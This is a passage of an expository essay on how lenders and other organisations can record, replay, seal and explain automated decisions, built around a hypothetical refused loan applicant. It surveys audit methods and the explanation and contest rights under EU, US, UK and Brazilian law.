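If the lender kept everything except the old model, a reviewer would have to use the new one, which subtracts 0.05 for each point of debt ratio instead of 0.04. Ana's correct ratio of 25% would then give log-odds of −0.5 + 1.8 − 1.25 + 0.2 = 0.25. Because that is below the cutoff of 0.405, the reviewer would conclude that the mistake made no difference, even though the old model would have given 0.5, which was enough for approval.

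If the lender kept the model but overwrote the inputs, the reviewer would get an approval on rerunning it and couldn't tell why the lender had refused her. The reviewer also needs a record of where each input came from. If a credit bureau supplied the €12,600 figure and the lender corrects only its own copy, the bureau's next update may restore the old loan to her record.

A reviewer needs the original score to compare with the restored model's output and check that the lender has restored the right model. The reviewer also needs the threshold to tell whether Ana's corrected probability of 0.62 would have been enough for approval.

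A lender should keep a copy of its letter to Ana, because otherwise it can drop a reason she has disproved and offer another. US courts don't let public agencies switch reasons this way. As *Record Sufficiency* explains, courts judge an agency on the grounds it gave when it acted, and the agency may later elaborate on those grounds but not add new ones. The rule doesn't bind a private lender, but Ana has the same interest in knowing which reason she has to answer. If the lender used an explanation method to produce the letter, it should also record whom the software compared her with, since that choice can change her "main reason" from her debts to her income.

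Records of human involvement are probably the easiest to neglect. A signature shows that a loan officer was involved, but not whether the officer opened the file, saw anything besides the score, or had the authority to overrule it. *Record Sufficiency* cites the legal scholar Jennifer Cobbe, who notes that the law may need a way for officials to show that they didn't simply adopt a system's output.

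Much of this is the same for thousands of applicants. Cobbe, Lee and Singh divide automated decision-making into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation, and set out what an organisation should record at each stage. The lender needs to record only once which past loans it used for training and why it chose 0.60. Each applicant's record can refer to that document.

### Ten questions about a record

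*Record Sufficiency* calls a record sufficient if it is true and if people can use it, together with the material it refers to but nothing else, to explain the decision, see the limits of what it establishes, repeat it, and challenge it. The paper derives ten questions from these four uses by leaving out one answer at a time and checking which use fails. Its examples are a dataset label, an image licence and a change to a clinical trial, but the questions also apply to a loan decision.

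| Question | The answer in Ana's case | What readers need it for |
|---|---|---|
| Who asserted what? | Ana, that she is a good enough risk for this loan | Explain, repeat, challenge |
| Why was the matter not already settled? | Nobody can observe in advance whether she will repay | Explain, see limits |
| What material did the decision rest on? | Her income, debts and time at her address, with sources and dates | Explain, repeat, challenge |
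| Who or what decided? | A particular version of the model, and any officer who signed | Explain, challenge |
| Under which rule, and how did it apply? | Approve above 0.60; her estimate was 0.525 | Explain, repeat, challenge |
| What was the result, and where and how long does it hold? | A refusal of this loan, on this application only | All four |
| What does the result not establish? | That she would default, or that other lenders should refuse her | See limits |
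| What must stay true for it to hold? | That she owes €12,600 | See limits, challenge |
| Can anyone repeat it, and which parts not? | The score, yes; an officer's judgement, no | Repeat |
| Where can someone challenge it, and on what grounds? | A named department, which accepts proof that a figure is wrong | Challenge |

The question about what must stay true would help Ana most. If the lender had recorded that the refusal depended on debts of €12,600, her bank's letter would plainly undermine the refusal. Nobody has tested whether people with such records contest decisions more successfully, and the author wrote the questions with their own earlier record format in mind, so other lists might work as well.

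*Record Sufficiency* also applies the distinction between explanation and justification to records. Records of the evidence show how a decision arose, while records of the rule and the authority behind it show why it stands. With a perfect log, anyone could reproduce Ana's 0.525 and still not know why the lender set the threshold at 0.60 or counts a recent move against people. Somebody with the authority to set those rules has to supply the reasons, preferably at the time, because readers can't tell whether reasons given later are honest or a rationalisation.

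Software can check whether a record is complete in form, but passing that check is weak evidence that the record is useful. The format that *Record Sufficiency* tested accepted a record in which all 19 fields that should have answered the ten questions were empty. Additional checks caught the empty record but missed a false record of the dataset decision, in which the author had rewritten a dissenting vote as agreement. To expose the false record, a reviewer would have had to compare it with a log that the decision-maker didn't write.

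Real records can be just as uninformative. Online platforms in the EU have to give reasons when they restrict what someone has posted, and they submit these statements to a public database. *Record Sufficiency* examined 25 statements, one per platform, and 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. One platform had filled the required field for the facts with the French word for "empty", so making a field compulsory clearly doesn't ensure that it contains an explanation. None of the 25 mentioned how to challenge the decision, although platforms must include this in the version they send to the user. The counts are rough because a language model graded the statements, though the author checked its work.

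### Running the decision again

A replay repeats a decision from its record. For Ana, a reviewer would

1. restore the stored inputs, model version and settings,
2. run the model and check that it gives the recorded 0.525,
3. correct her debts and run it again, which gives 0.62, and
4. compare the result with the stored threshold of 0.60.

If the second step fails, the third is worthless, because the reviewer is testing some other model.

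A replay can also reveal that a system misapplied a good rule. In another constructed case in *Record Sufficiency*, a system flags a change to a clinical trial's main outcome as "material". The rule covers only changes made after the trial began enrolling patients, and this change came earlier. The system read the start date but never compared it with the date of the change. The record is truthful and complete, so anyone who applies the stated rule to the listed evidence will see that the decision is wrong.

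Replaying a decision is harder when a language model made or drafted it, because the same input may not produce the same text twice. One reason is that developers usually set these models to pick each next piece of text at random from the more likely candidates. Developers can switch off this random selection or store the random numbers it uses.

Another cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. With four digits, 1000 + 0.4 rounds back to 1000, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 1000. But 0.4 + 0.4 + 1000 gives 1001. Servers handle many users' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order of the additions. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the text depends on that word. In *Defeating Nondeterminism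 in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab ran a large open-weight model 1,000 times on one prompt with the random choice of words switched off, and got 80 different texts. When they rewrote the software to keep the order of the additions fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical.

An agency that rents a commercial model usually can't make that change, and the vendor may alter or retire the model before anyone complains. The agency should therefore store the output and everything that went into it. If the model is still available, a reviewer could run it 100 times on the same input. If it recommended refusing a benefit claim in only 60 of those runs, this would show that the original result depended partly on chance, though not that the record was false. That is as good a reason for a second look as disagreement among equally good scoring models. *Record Sufficiency* allows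 for decisions that nobody can repeat, as long as the record makes clear which parts can't be repeated and why.

### Sealing the rule in advance

All of this assumes that the lender hasn't changed its records. After Ana complains, the lender could claim that its threshold had always been 0.63, so her corrected score of 0.62 would still be too low. It could avoid suspicion by publishing the threshold and the model beforehand, but it may have reasons to keep them secret.

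Kroll, Huey and colleagues proposed a way round this in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), using what cryptographers call a commitment. It works like a sealed envelope that the lender hands over before it makes any decisions. The lender puts its rule, including the model and the threshold, into a file, adds a long random number *r*, and calculates

c = H(rule, r)

*H* is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the file, or find a different file with the same code. The lender publishes *c* and keeps the rule and *r* secret. If Ana later disputes the refusal, the lender shows both to a court or regulator, who recalculates the code. If the lender has changed the threshold from 0.60 to 0.63, the codes won't match. Without the random number *r*, a competitor who knew everything but the threshold could find it by trying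 0.50, 0.51 and so on until the code matched.

Kroll and colleagues combine commitments with zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The lender could prove to Ana herself that the rule it had committed to, applied to the inputs in her file, produces a refusal, and she would learn nothing more about the rule. Such proofs take far more computing than the decision does, which long confined them to small models. But by 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang's zkLLM could produce one in under 15 minutes for a run of a language model with 13 billion parameters, far more than a typical credit model has.

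Engineers can protect logs in a similar way by including in each entry the hash of the one before, so that altering an old entry breaks the chain. *Record Sufficiency* describes a survey by Chappidi and colleagues of 100 practitioners, some of whom reported that coworkers had adjusted or falsified records. In one account, people changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards. If an outsider had held the hashes, the auditors could have caught this.

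A hash protects a false entry just as well as a true one. The lender could hash an entry saying that Ana owes €12,600, and she would still not owe it. An unaltered log may also be incomplete. Zhao and colleagues showed that a log written only by the organisation under audit can't establish that nothing was left out. A zero-knowledge proof that the lender followed its rule gives Ana no reason to think the rule is good. It may even leave her worse off than a readable formula would, because she can verify the result but not criticise it.

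### One decision or the whole system

An organisation may prefer to answer complaints by pointing to an audit of its system. New York City, for instance, requires a yearly independent bias audit of software that employers use to make hiring decisions. These audits report the share of each group that the software selects and the ratios between those shares. Under the usual American rule of thumb, each group's share should be at least four-fifths of the highest share.

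Software can meet that standard and still treat individuals unfairly. A tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women has a perfect ratio, but it may have rejected ten of the women because they once played for a women's football club, and advanced ten others only because it gives extra points for a particular women's college. The ten rejected women have lost their chance because of their sex, but the audit doesn't show this because the two effects cancel out.

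Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, tries to find such people. The method takes one applicant, replaces the protected features and their close proxies with the values of the most favoured group, leaves the qualifications alone, and scores the applicant again. In symbols, the shift is

Δ(x) = s(x) − s(x′)

where *s* is the score and x′ the altered record. The software flags the decision if the alteration moves the applicant across the threshold. The distance to the threshold matters a great deal. Barach had earlier measured bias as the share of a score that came from protected features, and this did worse than chance at finding the affected decisions, because a candidate far below the cutoff can have a large share and no prospect of a different result.

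Barach tested the method on census records, treating an income above $50,000 as a successful application. When reviewers used the method to choose 5% of the decisions to review, they found 55% of the people harmed by the protected features, compared with 6% when they chose by group membership. Barach counts people as harmed if the alteration would reverse their rejection, so these figures are less impressive than they look. They show that the size of the shift is a good guide to where reviewers should start, but not that an independent judge would call the same decisions unfair.

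Conversely, the system can be at fault even when every individual record is in order. When Barach corrected the flagged decisions, the ratio between the groups improved substantially but didn't reach the legal standard, because features that counted as merit were correlated with the protected ones. The method also tests only the proxies that the auditor lists. If the auditor of Ana's lender doesn't list time at an address as a proxy for ethnic origin, every applicant's shift will be zero, even if people of her origin are denied more loans because they move more often.

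Neither kind of audit would have found that Ana's record still listed a loan she had repaid. The error has nothing to do with bias, and one outdated debt doesn't noticeably change the results for a whole population. So the lender can't use a good audit to dismiss her complaint, or a well-kept file on Ana to show that its system is fair.

### How long the records last

The EU's AI Act treats credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. A system's provider and the organisation using it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Banks keep these logs under the record-keeping rules for financial services. Providers must also keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market.

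The Act specifies the minimum contents of a log only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and who verified it. For other high-risk systems, the logging article states what logs are for, such as identifying risks and monitoring how the system operates. It doesn't explicitly require the lender to record its threshold or what the loan officer saw.

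These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring, so Ana can't count on them for a refusal in 2026.

Six months is also short compared with how long disputes take. In January 2024 a woman in Italy complained to the data protection authority, the Garante, about what had happened when a bank refused her a loan. The Garante decided the case in October 2026, 33 months later.

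### Who holds the file?

The woman worked for Poste Italiane, the Italian post office, which offers "BancoPosta" loans that Deutsche Bank provides. *Italy fines Poste Italiane €48,000 over BancoPosta loan privacy notice* (Rijo, 2026) translates her complaint from the decision. According to the complaint, the bank refused her and entered her net income and existing financial commitments into a shared platform. Colleagues who handled loan applications and anyone using the workstation of one post office's director could see the entry. In its privacy notice, the bank had promised to tell Poste only the outcome of its credit check.

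The contracts between Poste and Deutsche Bank described each as a processor for the other, meaning a company that handles data only on another's behalf. The Garante disagreed. In its note on the two decisions, quoted in Help Consumatori's *Prestiti BancoPosta, il Garante Privacy sanziona Poste Italiane*, it found that Poste collected applications and identified a suitable product, while Deutsche Bank assessed creditworthiness and made the final decision on its own. Each was therefore a controller, responsible for its own use of the data, and should have told applicants that the other received their data. The Garante fined Poste €48,000 and the bank €33,000. Poste had argued that a short notice spares people "privacy fatigue", but the Garante held that brevity doesn't justify leaving out essential information.

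An applicant who doesn't know which company decided will probably ask the one she dealt with. Contestability's *Before a refused applicant can contest the grounds* points to the bank's account of the process, in which applicants learn only the outcome, through Poste, and see none of the credit analysis. The bank can use a free-text note to tell Poste why it refused someone, so that Poste can explain the refusal to them. In this case, the note also contained the applicant's financial details.

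The entry that could have helped Poste explain the refusal also exposed her finances to her colleagues. Help Consumatori reports that Deutsche Bank has since told its staff to limit the personal and credit data in such messages. That protects applicants' privacy, but it may leave Poste with less to tell them about a refusal.

The case also shows how a privacy remedy can destroy evidence. The woman had asked both companies to delete her data, and both did so during the investigation. This was what she wanted, because she was objecting to the use of her data. Someone disputing the refusal itself would need to get a copy of the file before asking for its deletion.

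Contestability points out that the decisions neither find that any part of the process was automated nor assess whether the bank gave her adequate reasons. They are evidence about divided files, not about opaque models. But using a model divides the files further, since a bureau may hold the data, a software company may hold the model and its logs, and the lender may hold only the score and the letter.

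A fuller audit trail also intrudes more on privacy. It exposes detailed records of Ana's finances to more people and for longer, and a log of everything her loan officer opened is a form of workplace surveillance. The lender can reduce these intrusions by restricting access to the records and deleting them once the time for complaints has passed.

The lender could also give Ana a copy of her own record with the refusal, including the inputs, their sources, the score and the cutoff. If the lender signed the copy digitally, she could prove it was genuine even after the lender had deleted the original. The AI Act's logging duties don't give her this, because they require companies to keep logs but not to show them to the people concerned. Unless some other right of access applies, Ana might never see the record of the lender's mistake.

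## What explanations and appeals does the law guarantee?

If Ana lives in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how organisations there use personal data, gives her another right of access. Under Article 15, she can ask the lender for a copy of the data it holds about her, and the lender normally has a month to answer. The copy would show debts of €12,600, and Article 16 then entitles her to have that figure corrected.

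These rights apply whether a model or a loan officer refused the applicant a loan. She can use them to get an accurate file, but not a new decision. To make the lender explain how it used her data and reconsider the refusal, she has to rely on the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, which cover fewer cases.

### When a machine decides alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), set out three conditions for this right to apply. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

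The court reads Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody has objected. There are three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or carrying out a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and includes suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

Ana's lender would probably rely on the contract exception. European regulators interpret "necessary" narrowly, so a lender with few applicants and plenty of loan officers might struggle to show that it needs full automation. Even if it succeeds, it must let Ana ask for a person to intervene, give her side and contest the decision. The GDPR gives almost no detail on how this should work. It sets no standard of proof and doesn't specify what the reviewer must look at.

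Ana also has rights to information. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations that make automated decisions of this kind to tell people so in advance, to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", and to describe the likely consequences. Article 13 covers data Ana supplies herself, and Article 14 covers data from elsewhere, such as a credit bureau. Article 15 lets her ask for the same information later.

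All this depends heavily on the word "solely". If a loan officer seriously considered Ana's file and could have approved her, Article 22 doesn't apply, and the lender may not have to explain the model's logic. An officer's signature alone isn't enough to avoid Article 22. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* reports that the Dutch data protection authority doesn't count a rubber stamp as human involvement.

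### The argument over a right to an explanation

The phrase "right to an explanation" doesn't appear in Article 15 or Article 22 of the GDPR. The regulation mentions an explanation of the decision only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble. Recitals help courts interpret the articles but aren't binding by themselves.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi concluded in 2017 that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation of a particular decision. They argued that Articles 13 to 15 required only an explanation of how a system works in general. Articles 13 and 14 apply before any decision has been made, and Article 15 uses the same words, including "envisaged consequences", which sounds like a forecast. Lawmakers had also considered putting a right to an explanation in the binding text but had left it in the preamble.

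Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year that information is "meaningful" only if it helps the person do something, and that people need to understand a decision to contest it. They also doubted that the two kinds of explanation can be separated so clearly. Someone who has the formula behind Ana's refusal and her three inputs can work out exactly why she was below the cutoff.

The CJEU has since come down mostly on the side of Selbst and Powles, in two cases about credit scores.

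### A score can itself be a decision

In the SCHUFA case, a bank refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after the bureau gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her her data and delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to reveal the features and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

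This would have left OQ with nobody to ask. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but said it had made no decision, while the bank had made the decision but generally wouldn't know how the score was calculated. The CJEU held that calculating the score is already an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was insufficient.

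The ruling is less clear about a bank that treats the score as one consideration among several. A bureau's lawyers will say that such a bank doesn't draw strongly on the score, and the applicant has no statistics to rebut them. The CJEU also didn't settle whether SCHUFA's scoring was lawful. It left the German court to decide whether German law authorised the scoring, which that court seriously doubted.

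### What counts as an explanation

In the other case, a mobile phone operator refused a woman called CK a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. When the Austrian data protection authority told Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment, the company went to court. It had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the score it showed her indicated very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

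An Austrian court ruled for CK in 2019, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already told her enough. CK went to court again. The new court appointed an expert, who thought she should receive her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. So that she could check this, the expert also wanted the company to list scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

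In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that Article 15 gives people a genuine right to an explanation of how the mechanism works and of its result. It reasoned that people can't effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It must do this concisely and in plain language, however complex the system is.

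The court didn't adopt the expert's list. It said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. It suggested that the Austrian court might instead accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

Such an explanation could work well for Ana. Suppose the lender writes that it used an income of €36,000, debts of €12,600 and 2 years at her address, and that it would have approved her with debts of about €9,800. She owes €9,000, so she can see at once that she was refused because of the mistake. But the lender could instead write that €6,200 more income would have been enough, and the judgment doesn't specify which variation a company has to choose. Ana would then have to find the mistake through her separate right to a copy of her data, which the court preserved.

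The judgment does not require the lender to justify its threshold or its choice to count a recent move against people. The right covers what Vredenburgh would call a causal explanation but excludes most of the normative explanation.

### Who may see a trade secret?

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a business secret. The CJEU held that a country can't decide the outcome in advance with a general rule. If a company believes that an explanation would expose a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see.

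This resembles Cofone and Strandburg's proposal to vary disclosure by audience. It also partly addresses the Austrian court's worry that a company could send a false explanation without anyone knowing, since an authority that holds the formula and the inputs can check the explanation. Because Ana can't check it herself, she has to suspect something before anyone looks, and a plausible letter gives her little reason for suspicion.

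### Article 86 and other new EU rules

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people an explicit right to an explanation. According to the text reproduced in RGPD's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, the right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

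Unlike Article 22, this right covers decisions in which a person also took part. If Ana's loan officer used the score and his own judgement, she could ask about both. But the right applies only to uses on a fixed list, which includes credit scoring, hiring and public benefits. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes that it excludes safety components in critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and water supply, and doesn't apply where EU law provides otherwise. The right doesn't let people contest the decision, but anyone who thinks someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the kind of body that also checks product safety.

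Even the type of model may matter. Ana's lender uses logistic regression, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system suggest that some uses of logistic regression fall outside that definition.

It is unclear whether Article 86 already applies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which the Commission proposed in 2025 and which became law in July 2026, postpones the main rules for systems such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027. But it doesn't amend Article 86, which is in a different chapter, and FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general start date remained 2 August 2026. On a literal reading, people have had the right to an explanation since then. A lender could reply that the rules defining a high-risk system don't apply until December 2027, so there is not yet any high-risk system to explain.

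Waiting may not help Ana either. The amended Act covers high-risk systems that were in use before its high-risk rules start only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A lender that leaves its old model alone could argue that it never owes an Article 86 explanation. (Public authorities can't rely on this indefinitely, because systems intended for their use must comply by August 2030.)

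For loans, the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive may matter more, though it is less well known. Its rules apply from 20 November 2026 and cover any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. Applicants can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, give their point of view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. If Ana applied again now, the lender could no longer avoid these duties by having an officer sign the letter.

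Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting it, and PPC Land describes the result as a set of conditions for permissible processing instead of an individual right. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that the change would abandon a prohibition with limited exceptions. The *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), from the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, set out a counter-proposal in February. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the Council's apparent removal of the new structure for Article 22. The text was not yet final in August 2026, so the existing article and the CJEU's reading of it remained the law.

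### The Dutch regulator and Uber

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has done unusually detailed work on what companies must tell people. On 21 April 2026 it published draft guidelines on the right to an explanation, which cover the content, timing and presentation of explanations, according to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026). The authority gave its reasons for the draft in a workshop notice, CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*: automated decisions are increasing rapidly, companies are building language models into workplace software, and some of these systems are black boxes.

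Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (2026) reports that organisations would have to provide two forms of explanation. The draft guidance also discusses where a general explanation ends and a specific one begins, and how far trade secrets can limit disclosure. This distinction fits the GDPR, which gives people general information before a decision and lets them ask about their own case afterwards. The authority planned to publish a final version later in 2026. The draft interprets the law and can't add to it, but a Dutch lender that ignored the final version would risk a fine, because the same authority imposes them.

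In August 2026 the authority fined Uber €824,990,000. According to its statement, quoted in Security Affairs' *When the Algorithm Fires You*, Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or when customers' ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated them when ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their Uber income while their accounts were inactive. The authority found that Uber had broken the prohibition on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about these decisions.

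The case began when more than 170 drivers in France filed a complaint, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions*. CNIL, the French regulator, worked on it with the Dutch authority, which led because Uber's main European establishment is in the Netherlands. The Dutch authority had already fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in 2024 for transferring their data outside the EU.

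Uber disputes the decision and said it would appeal. According to Reuters' *Data Protection Authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions and deactivations* (2026), the company says its policies include human reviews and opportunities for drivers to dispute decisions, and it denies that it automated permanent deactivations. The appeal may therefore depend on what Uber's reviewers did rather than on how its software works. An Amsterdam appeal court considered this question in 2023, in a case brought by several drivers, and found that human involvement in their deactivations was little more than symbolic.

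The fine is the second largest under the GDPR, after one of €1.2 billion on Meta. It gives other companies a strong reason to check whether their own human reviewers actually review decisions. The drivers receive none of the money and would have to claim compensation separately. EU law on platform work has also become stricter. Under the Platform Work Directive, which member states had to implement by 2 December 2026, only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. This is close to the right to a human decision that Susienka defends.

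### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but since the 1970s it has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days and either state the specific principal reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant how to get them. These requirements apply whether a model or a person made the decision.

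Under the federal rules, a lender can't just cite its internal standards or tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score. Ana's notice of "insufficient credit standing" would almost certainly break these rules. In 1983 a federal appeals court faulted the finance arm of General Motors for telling an applicant that his credit references were "insufficient".

The reasons must also be the factors the lender actually scored, even if the applicant won't see how they relate to creditworthiness. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the main federal regulator, said in 2022 that lenders must meet this requirement even if their models are too complex to understand.

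The official commentary describes how a lender can pick the main reasons from a score. The lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or below the average of all applicants. It may also use other methods that give similar results. The first two methods resemble the comparisons that gave Ana different main reasons. The commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to be helpful. Ana's lender could list all three of its features, but a lender whose model uses hundreds has many more to choose from.

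Federal law gives Ana no right to have the lender reconsider. However, if the outdated loan record came from a credit bureau, the Fair Credit Reporting Act would require the lender to name the bureau and would let Ana get a free copy of her report and dispute the entry. The bureau would then usually have 30 days to investigate. Once the entry was corrected, she could reapply, but the original refusal would stand unless the lender chose to change it.

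### The Houston teachers

The US Constitution also forbids public bodies from taking away someone's liberty or property without due process. Teachers whose contracts protect them from arbitrary dismissal have a property interest in their jobs. In 2017 a federal court in Texas applied the due process requirement to the value-added scores that Houston's schools used to dismiss teachers.

SAS, the software company that calculated the scores, treated its method as a trade secret. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores with the limited access available. The court held that the teachers' claim could go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores and so protect themselves against losing their jobs by mistake. This danger was real, because the district refused to correct known errors.

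The court did not order SAS to reveal its method. It reasoned that if a public body makes important decisions with a secret algorithm that nobody can check, the proper remedy is to end the policy. This sensibly puts the burden on the school district, which chose a product it couldn't account for and could choose another. The court rejected the argument that the scores were too inaccurate to use, since the Constitution lets governments use quite imprecise methods as long as they are rational.

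The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers because of such scores while they remained unverifiable. So no court gave a final judgment on the claim, and the reasoning binds nobody else. Even if it did, it wouldn't help Ana against a private lender. In *Loomis*, where the decision-maker was a public court, the judges accepted access to the inputs as enough.

### Colorado and California

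Some American states have begun to fill the gap for private decisions. Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024, postponed it, and in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower statute on automated decision-making that applies from 1 January 2027. The new statute covers technology that materially influences important decisions, such as those about loans, jobs and housing. After an unfavourable decision, the organisation must give the person a plain-language notice describing the decision and the technology's role in it. The person can correct wrong data and ask for human review where that is commercially reasonable. The state's attorney general is responsible for making detailed rules for these notices and has sole power to enforce the statute.

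A lender could argue that reviewing refused loans is never "commercially reasonable", because reviewing every one is expensive. Unless the rules say when cost is a valid excuse, this argument will be strongest for the organisations with the most refusals to review.

California's privacy regulator has also written rules for automated decision-making technology, and businesses that already use it have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules apply when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in an important decision. They define human involvement more precisely than the GDPR's text does. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

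People in California can ask a business about the purpose of its decision-making technology, its logic and the result it led to in their case. They can also opt out beforehand, although a business generally doesn't have to offer this if it lets them appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. But California's privacy law exempts much of the personal information that federal financial privacy law covers, so many loan applicants may get little from these rules.

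### Britain and Brazil

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but rewrote Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, organisations have been able to make significant decisions automatically on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using data. The old restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. For every significant automated decision, organisations must give the person information about it and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. The Act also defines a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement, a test that regulators elsewhere have had to read into the word "solely".

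Whether people like Ana are worse off under this change depends on how one sees the old prohibition. British lenders no longer have to show that full automation is necessary, but most claimed that it was, and Ana keeps the right to challenge the result.

Brazil's 2018 data protection law gives people the right to request a review of fully automated decisions that affect their interests, including decisions about their credit profiles. The organisation must provide clear information about its criteria and procedures on request, subject to trade secrets. If it withholds information as a trade secret, the national data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination.

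The original text of Brazil's law promised review by a human being. The government removed this promise in 2018, before the law took effect, and when Congress tried to restore a version of it in 2019, President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed it. A Brazilian lender can therefore answer a request for review by having software reassess the application. That might be enough for Ana, since her lender's model approves her once her debts are recorded correctly, but it would be useless to someone whose circumstances the model can't take into account.

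| Law | What triggers it | Explanation owed | Right to contest | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU) | Solely automated decision with significant effects | Procedure and principles actually applied | Yes, with human intervention | Data protection authorities and courts |
| Consumer Credit Directive (EU) | Credit assessment that involves automated processing | The assessment, its logic and its effect on the decision | Yes, by requesting a review | National authorities |
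| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | Decision based on certain high-risk AI systems | The system's role and the decision's main elements | No | Market surveillance authorities |
| Credit laws (US) | Refusal of credit | Specific principal reasons | Only against errors in a credit report | Federal regulators and courts |
| Due process (US) | Public body takes away liberty or property | Enough to challenge the decision meaningfully | Yes | Courts |
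| Colorado, from 2027 | Technology materially influences an important decision | The decision and the technology's role | Human review where commercially reasonable | Attorney general |
| California | Technology replaces human judgement in an important decision | Purpose, logic and result | Opt-out, or an appeal to a human instead | Privacy agency and attorney general |
| UK | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision | Yes, with human intervention | Information Commissioner |
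| Brazil | Solely automated decision that affects someone's interests | Criteria and procedures | Yes, but perhaps only by software | Data protection authority |

### Is respect the reason for these rights?

Dignity is rarely the stated reason for a right to an explanation. Brazil comes closest, since its data protection law lists human dignity among the foundations of the whole statute. The GDPR's preamble says that data processing should "serve mankind", but in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* the CJEU relied on the fundamental right to data protection and on people's need to understand a decision before contesting it. American credit law is meant mainly to prevent discrimination and inform consumers, and the Houston ruling protected the teachers' property.

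The European Commission's original 1990 proposal for a rule on automated decisions is closer to the philosophers' concerns. The Commission wanted to protect people's interest in taking part in decisions that are important to them. It worried that powerful institutions would judge individuals by their "data shadow" and leave them unable to influence the outcome. This concern is about agency, so it applies even when the decision is correct.

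The reason given for requiring explanations affects what people can claim. If explanations exist only to let people contest decisions, a lender might owe none to someone who has no realistic chance of changing the result. Rubel and colleagues would disagree, because they think people also have a claim to understand the important facts of their own lives. The CJEU hasn't had to choose between these views, because both women in its cases had something to dispute.

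### Are legal explanations hollow?

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale warned in 2017 of a "transparency fallacy". They argued that a right to an explanation leaves individuals to police complex systems, which most lack the time, expertise or money to do. The Dutch authority's survey supports this worry. According to PPC Land, it found that nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions.

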